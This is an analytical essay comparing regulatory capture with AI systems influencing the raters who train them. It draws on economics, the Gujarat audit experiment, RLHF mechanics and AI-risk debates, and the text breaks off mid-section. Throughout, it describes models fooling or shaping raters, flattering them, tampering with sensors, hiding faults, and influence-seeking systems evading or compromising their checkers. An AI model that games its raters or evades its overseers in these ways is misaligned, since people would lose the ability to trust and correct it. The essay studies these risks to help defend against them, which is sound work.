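# How AI systems influencing their raters differs from firms capturing their regulators

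## How firms capture regulators and how AI systems are trained on ratings

Developers train chatbots and other AI systems partly on ratings. A rater scores what the system produced, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The rater may be a paid worker, a user or another AI system (an AI grader). The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. For example, approval stands in for correctness, but raters approve some wrong answers.

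Hardly anyone disputes that these proxies have flaws, but people disagree about whether developers can reliably correct them. Optimists argue that developers notice faults as they appear and repair the ratings, so training stays roughly on course even though no single version of the target was right. Critics reply that this depends on the people and models who notice the faults, and that the system in training can influence them. They cite regulatory capture as a precedent, in which a regulator whose job was also to correct faults as they appeared comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public.

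No published work seems to make the whole comparison. The economists and political scientists who studied capture were not writing about AI, so any link between their work and AI training is an inference.

### Why industries win

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave the best-known explanation of regulatory capture in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He starts from the power to coerce, which only the state has. An industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes for its product, or fix prices. He argues that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

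Stigler used trucking as an example. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight away from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana capped the payload at 7,000 pounds for a truck that served two or more railroad stations, and at 14,000 pounds for a truck that served only one and so did not compete with the railroad. Stigler compared the 48 states and found that limits on four-wheel trucks were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer (so trucks threatened the railroads less) and where the roads were better. These three variables accounted for about half of the variation in the limits.

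Stigler put the cost of oil import quotas to Americans at $5 billion or more a year, and he thought voters would have rejected them in a direct and informed vote. But voters choose representatives, rarely and on all issues at once, and they have little reason to study a policy that costs each of them a few dollars. The industry has a great deal at stake and fewer members to organise. ProMarket (2021), an online publication on competition and regulation, traces this argument to Mancur Olson's theory of collective action, which holds that compact groups organise more easily than large, scattered ones. A politician who refuses industries' requests makes determined opponents of them, while the people whose money he saved hardly notice.

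Economists had long criticised the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal railroad regulator, for favouring railroads. Stigler compared this to criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. He argued that preaching to the commissioners would change nothing, and that reformers would have to change the commission's political support and reward commissioners on some basis other than their services to the railroads.

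Stigler's evidence did not fully support his thesis. He also tested when states began to license eleven occupations, from beauticians to pharmacists, but he called the results "not robust", and more than half of the coefficients were statistically insignificant. A later essay on ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* points out that Stigler did not use the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article; the phrase became associated with his argument later.

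### The channels of influence

Most accounts put lobbying and political money first. Stigler wrote that an industry must give a party the two things it needs, votes and resources, and the resources can be campaign contributions, fund-raising work or jobs for party workers. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, describe bribes as feasible but uncommon, and give more weight to indirect routes, including money and votes for elected officials who have influence over the agency. They also mention a cheaper favour, which is to refrain from criticising the agency in public. This suits officials who want a quiet life. Other economists have modelled firms that threaten political or legal retaliation against a regulator who would prefer to serve the public, causing the regulator to back down.

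The prospect of a later job in industry can influence officials without anyone proposing a deal. Laffont and Tirole quote a former assistant secretary of defence, who said that procurement officers risk their second careers if they control contractors too strictly. In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz use a model to show why a firm might prefer this route to bribery. Other officials can't see a hidden payment, but when a friendly ex-regulator gets a well-paid job, they can see that the firm rewards its friends. The practice can then become an industry norm without any explicit agreement, which leaves investigators with little to find.

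Laffont and Tirole model capture through control of information in detail. Their model has a firm, an agency and Congress. The firm knows whether its technology is efficient. Congress does not, and must pay enough to keep even an inefficient firm running, so an efficient firm profits if it can pass for an inefficient one. The agency sometimes discovers the truth. Its findings are hard evidence, which it cannot fabricate but can hide by claiming to have found nothing. An efficient firm therefore has a reason to buy the agency's silence. An inefficient firm does not, because it has no profit to protect.

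The last channel is a shared outlook. An official who deals with the same firms for years may come to think as they do and find it hard to imagine another approach. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture. It is the hardest channel to prove because no payment occurs and, as Carpenter and Moss note in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the official may not be fully aware of it. It is also the channel that most resembles what critics fear for raters, who receive no bribes or job offers from the systems they score.

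A shared outlook takes time to form, and one tradition ties capture to an agency's age. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the ICC. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision and would increasingly take the "railroad view of things" as it grew older. The political scientist Marver Bernstein drew on this letter in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the standard statement of the idea that agencies start out with public backing and drift toward the industry as they age. Carpenter and Moss argue that the letter shows only that one observer with a stake in the outcome predicted capture.

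*The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (Martimort, 1999) formalised the idea. In his model, capture comes from repeated interaction between an interest group and an agency, and institutions constrain the group's influence. The outcome depends on how much the firm, the regulator and the politicians overseeing the regulator care about the future, and on what each of them knows, not on the agency's age alone. A regulator who expects to deal with the same firm for a decade can trade favours with it over time, while an official who will soon leave cannot. For raters, this suggests asking whether anything in training rewards a model for securing a rater's future goodwill.

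### How much evidence a charge of capture needs

Stigler recommended working out the purpose of a regulation from its effects, by looking at who gains and who loses. Carpenter and Moss think this habit has done a lot of damage. Every regulation moves money from someone to someone else, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. They define capture more narrowly, as regulation moving consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and toward the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

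Someone who alleges capture has to give an account of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong, and show that policy shifted away from the public interest and toward the industry. They also have to show that the industry didn't just have a motive but acted on purpose, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Carpenter and Moss apply the same standard to cultural capture as to bribery.

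The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, calls this an exceptionally demanding definition and notes that the editors, Carpenter and Moss, admit that probably no case meets it without controversy. The closest candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by Stigler's account had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since 1938. Even there, Carpenter and Moss find it hard to prove that the industry acted deliberately and effectively. One can reasonably object that a test almost no case passes will miss real capture. They concede that they may under-diagnose it, but they think over-diagnosis is more common.

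They also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new agency and policy. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefits of regulation, but the public still benefits overall. The distinction depends on results, not motives, so regulation could count as weakly captured even if an official worked entirely for the industry. In the same book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter write that most and perhaps all regulatory systems suffer some undue influence, but they suspect strong capture is far less common.

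This distinction is useful for AI training. Showing that a model has influenced its raters would establish at most something like weak capture. It would not show that the ratings have become worse than useless, and the hopeful view is compatible with a good deal of weak capture.

Firms can capture regulators to get either more regulation or less. The industries Stigler described mostly wanted more, because it kept competitors out. Carpenter and Moss think the plausible cases of recent decades mostly involved pushing for weaker rules and enforcement, which they call corrosive capture. A rater who accepts worse and worse work looks more like a case of corrosive capture.

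### Training on ratings

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF: training a model to produce outputs that people, or a model imitating them, rate highly. In its usual form it goes like this:

1. Developers start with a language model that has already learned to predict text and, usually, to follow instructions from worked examples.
2. The model writes two or more answers to the same question, and a rater picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of such comparisons.
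3. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to these choices. It takes a question and an answer and produces a number, the reward.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that higher-scoring answers become more likely. Most versions subtract a charge for straying too far from the starting model.
5. Developers inspect the results, collect fresh ratings on the new outputs and often repeat the cycle.

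The usual formula for fitting the reward model is simple. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for two answers, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two responses have equal rewards, the formula predicts a 50% chance that a rater will prefer either one. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its chance rises to about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, to about 88%. Developers adjust the reward model until these predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible. The formula has no separate measure of whether a response is true or useful.

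An AI grader can replace the human in step 2, and for code or mathematics an automatic test can supply the reward directly. The term "optimizer" here covers both the model and the training process that makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent, because the two together create the pressure toward high scores.

Much of the dispute depends on distinguishing three quantities that are easily confused. For example, a user might ask whether two medicines are safe to take together.

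- What the developer wants is an answer that is true and serves the user.
- What raters approve is whatever a particular rater marks as good, perhaps with a few minutes to spare and no training in pharmacology.
- What the reward model predicts is its estimate of that approval, based on past comparisons, few of which concerned medicines.

Suppose the reward model has learned that long answers get high ratings, and the language model starts padding its answers. The reward model then predicts higher ratings than raters would give. Fresh ratings reveal this quickly, because raters find the padding tiresome and mark it down, and developers can refit the reward model. People who take the hopeful view are right that this kind of repair works.

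Now suppose the model gives a confident wrong answer about the medicines and the raters believe it. Their approval no longer matches what the developer wants. More ratings from the same raters will not help, since they will approve the answer again, and the refitted reward model will predict their mistake more accurately. Somebody has to bring in information from outside the ratings, such as a pharmacist's advice, a reference work or a report of harm. The capture objection has force in this case because correction depends on the judgement that the model's outputs may have affected.

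### Fooling a rater and shaping a rater

Fooling a rater means getting a good score for a bad output without changing the rater's standards. For example, a model might write a program that handles the two cases the rater tries but crashes on others. The rater wants working code and gives the program full marks because they believe it works. If fooling becomes more common, the false positive rate (the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as right) goes up.

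Shaping a rater means changing the rater's standards, beliefs or tastes, so that later scores change too. For example, a rater might read hundreds of fluent, confident answers a week. In the first week, she approves of an answer that admits doubt and offers two possibilities. By the tenth week, she finds such answers evasive and marks them down, whichever model wrote them.

One way to tell the cases apart is to give the rater the missing facts. The first rater will withdraw his marks if he is shown the crash. The second rater already knows the cautious answer was accurate and still likes it less, so there is no missing fact to give her. Shaping also lasts longer, because her later scores help train the next reward model, which is then used to train models that never influenced her.

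Firms both fool and shape their regulators. A company that hands over doctored safety data fools the agency, and cultural capture is a form of shaping. But in Laffont and Tirole's model, the firm pays a regulator who knows the truth to hide it, which is neither fooling nor shaping. This kind of capture seems to have no counterpart with human raters, because the AI system gives them nothing in exchange for a false score. That is less clear when the rater is also an AI system.

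### When influence pays

A rough inequality makes it easier to say where firms and AI systems differ. Trying to influence an overseer pays when

gain × chance of success > cost + chance of detection × penalty.

Neither of the economic works behind it contains this exact formula, which puts pieces of the two together. The penalty term comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. Becker assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. With income Y from the offence, probability p of conviction and punishment f, the expected utility is

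p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

For someone indifferent to risk, utility is just money, and the expression reduces to Y − pf. Deterrence then depends only on the product of the chance of conviction and the fine, so doubling either one deters equally. For people who like or dislike risk, the two changes deter by different amounts.

The cost term comes from Laffont and Tirole. In their model, a benefit worth $1 to the agency costs the firm $(1 + λ), where λ (lambda) covers the waste in paying covertly or in kind, which comes from legal exposure, clumsy favours and the agency's sense of public service. Congress can pay the agency extra for revealing what it knows. To buy the agency's silence, the firm must then replace that extra pay, and it no longer gains from doing so once (1 + λ) times the extra pay reaches the firm's stake. With a stake of 100 and λ at 0.25, Congress must offer 80 for an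 honest report. If stricter ethics laws raise λ to 1, 50 is enough.

Congress can also reduce what interest groups stand to gain or lose. The first result in Laffont and Tirole's published version (1991) is that organisations respond to the danger of capture in this way. Doing so weakens firms' incentives to cut costs. A loose equivalent in AI training would be to let ratings move the model less far from its starting point, which would make it somewhat less useful.

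To illustrate the inequality with invented numbers, let the gain be 100, the chance of success 0.3, the cost 10, the chance of detection 0.2 and the penalty 50. The left side is 100 × 0.3 = 30 and the right side is 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 20, so influence is worthwhile. If the penalty rises to 150, the right side becomes 10 + 0.2 × 150 = 40 and influence is no longer worthwhile. The two sides are equal if the penalty is 100, or if the overseer leaves it at 50 and doubles the chance of detection to 0.4.

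A firm's managers might calculate the expected gain from influencing a regulator. A model in training need not calculate anything, because training reinforces whatever scores better on average. Suppose that on some set of hard questions, raters accept honest answers 60% of the time. They accept misleading answers 80% of the time and catch them the other 20%. If accepted answers earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, honest answers average 0.6 and misleading ones average 0.8. Training will then make misleading answers more frequent, whether or not anything inside the model represents the rater or a plan to deceive. If a caught misleading answer instead earns −1, the average for misleading answers falls to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, the same as for honest ones. At −2 it falls to 0.4, and training favors honest answers.

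So a penalty counts only if it enters the reward. A fine on the developer, an angry newspaper story or a user who quietly leaves does nothing to the averages above unless someone turns it into a lower score or into new training data. (A model that knows how its training works might also reason about future penalties, but the basic mechanism does not require it.)

Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent, but training can shift a model's behaviour toward whatever sways raters without anyone intending it. By their definition, that would not be capture. Dropping this requirement seems reasonable for AI systems, since the damage to the ratings is the same with or without intent, but their other requirements should stay. Showing that a model has captured its raters requires a measure of good answers that does not come from those raters, evidence that scores have moved away from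 that measure, and evidence that the model's outputs caused the movement. Without these, raters who have come to like a model's answers may have done so because the answers are good. Causation should be easier to establish for AI systems than for agencies, because a developer can randomly assign raters to different models and compare the raters afterwards. Carpenter and Moss note that researchers studying regulation can rarely run anything like a randomised experiment.

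The differences between the two cases bear on different terms of the inequality, and some bear on several.

| Difference | Firms and regulators | AI systems and raters | What needs testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Rules and enforcement change over months or years | A training run can use many thousands of scores | Does influence build up before anyone corrects it? |
| Reach | A firm works on particular agencies and politicians | Every rated answer is a chance to affect a rater | Do many small influences add up or cancel out? |
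| Patience | A firm can spend now for a friendlier regulator later | The reward often covers only the present answer | Does training ever reward investment in changing a rater? |
| Penalties | Fines, prosecution, loss of a licence | Lower reward, retraining, withdrawal of the model | Which penalties change behaviour? |
| Rivals | Competitors, consumer groups and the press can contradict a firm | Other models and other raters can contradict a model | How independent are the contradicting voices? |
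| Growing capability | A firm's means of influence usually grow slowly | New models may persuade better and also check better | Which grows faster, persuasion or checking? |

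## The case that raters are easier to protect than regulators

People who expect AI training to stay on course can accept that firms influence their regulators. They can argue that a developer has far more power over a model than a state has over an industry, so influence over raters should be easier to prevent and undo.

### The record of corporations

The first part of this reading draws on *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. Grace sets out the standard argument for AI catastrophe in three steps. Superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals. Those goals will probably be very bad for people, because nobody knows how to specify good ones or how to make training produce them. Systems that capable could take control of the future, either quickly or by gathering power and resources over time.

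She then replaces "AI system" with "corporation" in the argument. A couple of parts don't carry over, but she thinks the argument works without them. Corporations pursue goals, a goal such as maximising revenue can conflict with the public interest, and large companies do things far beyond any individual's ability. By the same reasoning, corporations should have taken control of the future from humans. In fact they cause real problems, which people have more or less contained.

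So anyone who accepts the argument for AI has to say which difference between AI and firms matters. Grace suggests three. Firms are made of people, who can restrain them somewhat. Firms may also not be smart enough to take over, or not coherent enough, meaning that they don't pursue one set of goals consistently. She doesn't deny that these differences could be decisive, but she says the standard argument would have to mention them. She still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though she doesn't see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely.

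All three of her candidates would make AI systems more dangerous than firms, and critics of the hopeful reading rely especially on the point about human members. Elsewhere in the essay, Grace mentions differences that favour people. AI systems may never receive wages, since they don't need pay to work, and their owners would then keep the proceeds. Without legal rights, they would also be at a disadvantage in trade and politics. A firm can fund capture by paying for lobbying out of its revenue, but a model has no revenue to spend. But Grace also imagines a future in which AI systems own nothing and cannot vote, yet speak so persuasively that people might willingly hand them power. Persuasion is also how a model influences its raters.

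One objection to Grace's comparison is that it should use governments instead of companies. The governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company, and the largest risks should come from the most powerful organisations. Governments have built nuclear arsenals and have apparently come close to using them several times. Some have seized great power and brought disaster on many people. But no government has ever ruled everyone, and none seems to last forever. It isn't clear whether this record supports or undermines the argument for AI catastrophe, but it is less comforting than the record of companies.

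The objection also changes what the record of companies means. States don't let companies keep nuclear weapons, and they might well restrain a company that threatened to become a rival. Companies may have done limited damage partly because a stronger organisation stood over them. If so, their record is reassuring about AI only while developers remain stronger than their models. (This last step is an inference, and neither Grace nor her critics make it about raters.)

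### What a developer can do that a state cannot

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that developers are in a very strong position. Steven Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic, writes in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023) that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, "a tail risk worth considering".

A central part of their case is that AI systems are "white boxes", meaning that developers can read and change every number inside a model. Nobody can do this with a human brain. Developers also choose what the model sees in training and which of its actions earn reward. Parents and schools, by contrast, control only a small part of a child's surroundings and have to hope the child draws the intended lesson.

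Pope adds that AI systems are much better research subjects than people. A researcher can restore a model to its original state after each experiment, so one trial doesn't affect the next. Expensive control methods are also easier to justify, because a method that works on one copy of a model works on all of them.

Some critics accept much of this. In a comment on Byrnes's post, the AI researcher Sam Marks granted that developers have white-box access and better control over training environments, inputs and the reward signal. The disagreement is mostly about how much these advantages help.

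Belrose and Pope were writing about control of AI in general. Applying their argument to the protection of raters is an inference, but it seems a natural one. Because a model can't pay its raters or promise them jobs, the main channels of capture left open are control of information and a shared outlook, and a developer has several ways to limit both:

- It can choose the raters, move them between models and hide which model wrote an answer. It can also compare experienced raters with newcomers. If the experienced raters mark down a cautious answer that newcomers like, the developer has measured a shift in standards.
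- It can put the same question to a thousand copies of the model, none of which remembers the others. It can also change one detail, such as whether the prompt mentions that an expert will check the answer, and see whether the answers change. A state can't rerun a firm's last decade under different rules.
- It can examine the model's internal activity for signs that an answer differs from what the model represents as true. In Laffont and Tirole's model of capture, the firm profits because Congress cannot see its technology. A developer can at least look.
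- It can keep old answers and pay better-qualified raters to score them again, then retrain on the corrected scores.
- It can restore an earlier version of the model, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when an update made GPT-4o sycophantic.

A state has weak versions of some of these powers. It can rotate inspectors, for example, but it can't easily hide from an inspector which factory she is inspecting.

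### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence that such terms can work comes from pollution control in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits the factory in three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the factory and the state's pollution board. But the factory chose the auditor and paid for the audit. Auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). That was less than the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests some auditors never took them.

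Gujarat's audits were unreliable even though the scheme already had safeguards on paper. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, its teams needed a new certificate every two years, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half of these for new terms, which lasted two years:

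1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Technical staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. Auditors knew the percentage, but the visits were unannounced.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

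Toward the end, the colleges also re-checked a sample of the factories that had stayed on the old terms. Auditors there had reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles were over the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% were. Auditors had reported 73% of the readings as just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% in the re-checks. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory was within the limit.

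The new terms reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of terms at the same time, and they reported fewer readings within the limit for factories on the new terms. The improvement is therefore unlikely to have come from recruiting more honest auditors.

The factories also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, almost entirely because the dirtiest ones cleaned up. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the board's penalties. The board used its harshest measures, such as cutting off electricity, mostly against factories far over the limit, so better information gave those factories the most reason to clean up.

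The experiment cannot show how much each term contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own, but that comparison wasn't randomised. Duflo and colleagues think the terms depend on one another. Without re-checks, auditors could take the higher fee without changing how they report. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work, even with re-checks. Some false reporting continued during the experiment, and the researchers warn that re-checkers might start to collude with auditors over a longer period.

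The parallel with AI training is an inference, but each term has a plausible counterpart.

| Term in Gujarat | What it changed | Counterpart for raters |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Factories could no longer shop for a lenient auditor | Software gives answers to raters at random and hides which model wrote them |
| Flat pay from a central pool | Auditors lost no business by reporting high pollution | Raters earn the same whether they approve or reject an answer |
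| Re-checks of 20% of readings | Auditors risked exposure | Specialists score a random sample again, with more time and outside evidence |
| Pay for accuracy | Careful work earned more | Raters earn more when their scores match the specialists' |

A developer can introduce all of this much more easily than a state can. Industry in Gujarat went to court to remove the audit requirement, and lost. The board's leadership approved changes to the scheme in 2012, but according to 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, the revised version is dated January 2015. That was about nineteen years after the original scheme. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the experimenters' research network, confirms that the 2015 guidelines require random assignment. National rules took another decade. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental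 compliance & governance* dates them to 29 August 2025, and Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* says they also provide for random assignment.

Other countries have found even modest reforms difficult. Three former chairmen of the American securities regulator supported compulsory rotation of company auditors before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but the Act did not require it. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

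Models never hired their raters, so a developer doesn't have to end that arrangement. A model also can't sue, lobby a legislature or threaten to relocate, as a firm can. The developer can change the terms for the next batch of ratings and reverse the change if it does harm.

Re-checks can also be effective when they cover only a small share of the answers. In the earlier example, honest answers earned 0.6 on average and misleading ones 0.8, because raters accepted 80% of them. Now suppose that specialists re-check a random 20% of accepted answers and recognise every misleading one, which then earns −1 instead of 1. The average for misleading answers becomes

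0.8 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1)) = 0.48.

Honest answers still earn 0.6, so training now favours them, even though nobody re-checked four-fifths of the accepted answers.

### Noticing the fault and wanting to fix it

That calculation assumes that the specialists are always right. If they recognise only half of the misleading answers they re-check, the average rises to 0.64 and training favours misleading answers again. If they recognise none, the average returns to 0.8. With these numbers, the specialists must recognise more than five in eight for training to disfavour misleading answers. Otherwise, the developer must re-check more answers or impose a larger penalty. No penalty helps if the specialists believe the same wrong answers as the raters.

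In Gujarat, the re-checkers could take another sample from the same chimney. Some AI outputs can be re-checked in a similar way. A developer can test a program on new cases, or ask a pharmacist about two medicines. Advice about whether to leave a job, or a summary of a disputed question, is much harder to re-check because specialists may disagree about what a good answer is. An AI grader would be cheaper than a specialist, but one closely related to the model may share its mistakes.

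Most of the developer's other powers, such as rescoring old answers or restoring an earlier version, also depend on somebody suspecting a fault. If the model has changed its raters' tastes, restoring an earlier version won't change them back, so the developer will need new raters.

Looking inside the model could in principle reveal a fault that every rater missed. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, another response to Belrose and Pope, objects that having a model's numbers is different from understanding them. It also warns that some failures would be fatal, leaving no chance to "thumbs-down, retrain, and try again". The first objection is serious for raters, because a developer that can't interpret what it finds still has to rely on someone's judgement of the answers. The warning about fatal failures seems less relevant to ordinary faults in ratings. If a chatbot flatters its raters,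 its developer can still correct it later, though that may not hold for a much more capable system.

One of Belrose and Pope's arguments is weaker when applied to influence over raters than to AI in general. They argue that a model is unlikely to keep a secret plan through training, because training would repurpose the machinery behind it to improve the score. Byrnes replies that people can harbour a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it. Even if Belrose and Pope are right, their argument concerns tendencies that don't improve the score. Influencing a rater raises the score, so training would strengthen that tendency until someone corrected the ratings.

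The developer also has to want the correction. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* explains that the pollution board sought out researchers in 2009 because it knew the audits were unreliable. It had always had the power to strike off dishonest auditors, but it regarded the reports as useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

Developers have good reasons to correct many faults. Customers notice code that crashes, so developers want raters who can catch it. The incentive is weaker when users like the fault. If users come back more often to a model that flatters them, acting on accurate ratings would make the product less attractive.

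The developer chooses and pays the people who judge its product, so in this respect it resembles the factory owner more than the pollution board. The same arrangement failed in Gujarat. This conflict of interest matters more when ratings are supposed to convince the public that a model is safe than when the developer uses them privately to find faults it wants to fix. Blinding and rotation can protect raters from the model, but they don't stop a developer from ignoring a result it dislikes.

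## The case that raters are harder to protect than regulators

Critics of Grace's comparison accept that people have more or less contained corporations, but they attribute this to limits on corporations that AI systems may not share. If they are right, one can infer that the record of regulators is a poor guide to how well raters will resist influence from AI systems.

### Why corporations stay weaker than humanity

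One reply to Grace is that a corporation has no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. It employs only a small share of the population. It might still be dangerous if its members coordinated perfectly, but they only partly share its goals, and working together takes a lot of effort. Developers, by contrast, can keep making AI systems more capable and can run many copies of the same system.

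Grace asked what a slightly superhuman system could do. Her critics expect developers to keep going until some system is capable enough to overpower people. People want AI to do things that nobody can do now, such as preventing all disease. Competition also makes goals harder to reach. Winning an election, for example, takes more skill once the other side also uses AI to place its advertisements. The corresponding worry about raters is that developers will keep training on ratings after the work has become too difficult to judge.

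### Small errors and hidden errors

Grace also doubts that a slightly wrong goal must lead to disaster. Her critics agree if the goal is only slightly wrong everywhere, and a little algebra shows why. Let U(s) be the true value of an outcome s, and let U′(s) be the value that the proxy gives it. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε (epsilon). Let a be the outcome with the highest true value and b the outcome that the proxy ranks highest. Then

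U(b) ≥ U′(b) − ε ≥ U′(a) − ε ≥ U(a) − 2ε.

So choosing by the proxy loses at most 2ε of value. If values run from 0 to 100 and the proxy is never off by more than 1 point, the loss is at most 2 points.

The guarantee is of little use if the proxy is right almost everywhere but badly wrong in a few places. Suppose it scores 999 of 1,000 possible answers correctly, all at 90 or below, and gives the remaining answer 100 when its true value is 5. An optimizer will pick that answer. The average error over all 1,000 answers is less than 0.1 points, and a developer who checks a random 50 will miss the bad one 95% of the time.

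The critics expect errors in ratings to be of this hidden kind, because people judge badly only when they can't see the result. Their main example is an AI system that people judge by camera footage. The system can earn a high rating by producing a good outcome or by tampering with the camera. As with the wrong answer about the medicines, a more accurate reward model would not help.

They make a similar point about imitation. Image generators produce convincing faces, even though a small mistake would make a face look obviously wrong, because they imitate real examples. Their success therefore may not show that AI systems can learn delicate human standards. If a program instead searches for the image that a face detector scores highest, the result does not look like a face. A language model that imitates good answers is similarly safe, but one meant to beat every existing answer has only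 the score to guide it.

### Repairs that hide faults

The hopeful reading relies on trial and error, which stops working if a fix makes faults harder to see. Suppose a software executive pays her programmers to reduce the number of error messages on her dashboard. They can repair the errors or stop the program from reporting them, and her dashboard looks better either way. Nobody has to intend to deceive her, because the bonus goes to whichever team's messages decline.

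RLHF may have the same weakness. Suppose a model has 100 faults, and raters notice 80 of them. The developer trains the model on their ratings until they notice only 8. The ratings look identical whether training removed the other 72, leaving 28 faults in total, or removed only 40 and turned 32 into faults that raters overlook, leaving 60.

Some critics conclude that trial and error is almost certain to fail for very capable AI. Others object that it can partly succeed, because RLHF can fix some faults while hiding others. In both hypothetical cases, the model ends up with fewer faults than it started with. Whether that is enough depends on how hard the problem is and whether developers find better methods before they need them.

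Developers may also fail to look for the right thing. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and its harm to people became clear only after decades of wide use. Similarly, a developer that tests its AI system's answers for accuracy would not discover a slow change in its raters' tastes. It could hire experts to suggest what else to test, but it may struggle to choose good ones if it lacks their expertise, just as people who can't program struggle to tell good programmers from bad ones.

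Ordinary organisations hide problems all the time, and humanity has survived. The critics answer that the hidden problems often came out in a disaster, and that twentieth-century organisations could hardly cause one big enough to wipe out humanity. This answer applies only to failures that people could not recover from, where developers would have few attempts and each new model would change the problem they were trying to solve. It gives no reason to think that raters of ordinary chatbots are worse protected than regulators, who also learn from scandals and accidents.

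### Repairers with proxies of their own

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop RLHF, includes regulatory capture in an account of AI risk. He separates goals that people can measure quickly from goals that they can't. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but no quick measurement shows whether Bob has had good help deciding if Alice deserves his vote. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between what people can achieve on the two kinds of goal.

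Profit is a quick measure of what a firm does for its customers. Christiano expects that under strong enough optimisation, firms will increase profit mostly by "manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft". He therefore treats capture as one of the harms he predicts from AI, rather than as a model of what happens to raters.

He agrees with the hopeful reading about the early stages, when people will notice these problems, improve their proxies and add restrictions. But as the world becomes more complicated, he expects the repairs to become too hard for people to work out by reasoning. They will hand the job to systems that also learn by trial and error and also pursue something easy to measure. People may never all agree, at any one moment, that things have gone wrong. He thinks that in the short run the loss of control will look much like corporate lobbying against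 the public interest.

Ratings could develop the same way, though Christiano doesn't discuss this. Suppose a developer trains an AI grader to find bad answers and judges it by how often people agree with it. The grader learns to agree with people, including when they are wrong. A second grader judged the same way would have the same fault.

The second half of his essay describes a worse possibility, that training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. They would score well, since scoring well is a good way to gain influence. Christiano compares efforts to suppress them to an immune system, and argues that these efforts work only while the checker has some advantage in knowledge over what it checks. Once the influence-seekers can outthink the checker, they can avoid detection and perhaps compromise it too. He says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems.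 Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, which makes such systems more likely. But training changes a model gradually, so the model might settle into the intended behaviour before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

In the comments below the essay, Christiano writes that his median outcome is that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also thinks that most ways of tampering with sensors involve intermediate steps that a weaker AI system could recognise and penalise. He expects this protection to fail eventually, but quite late. It probably works better against tampering than against flattery, since a slightly flattering answer can pass for ordinary politeness.

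### What a firm's human members do

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have stayed useful to people partly through deliberate control, such as voting and consumer choice, and partly because they need people in order to function. A government needs officials to carry out its policies and security forces to enforce them, and both can refuse. As AI replaces human work, institutions have less need to keep people content, and people lose a way to restrain them.

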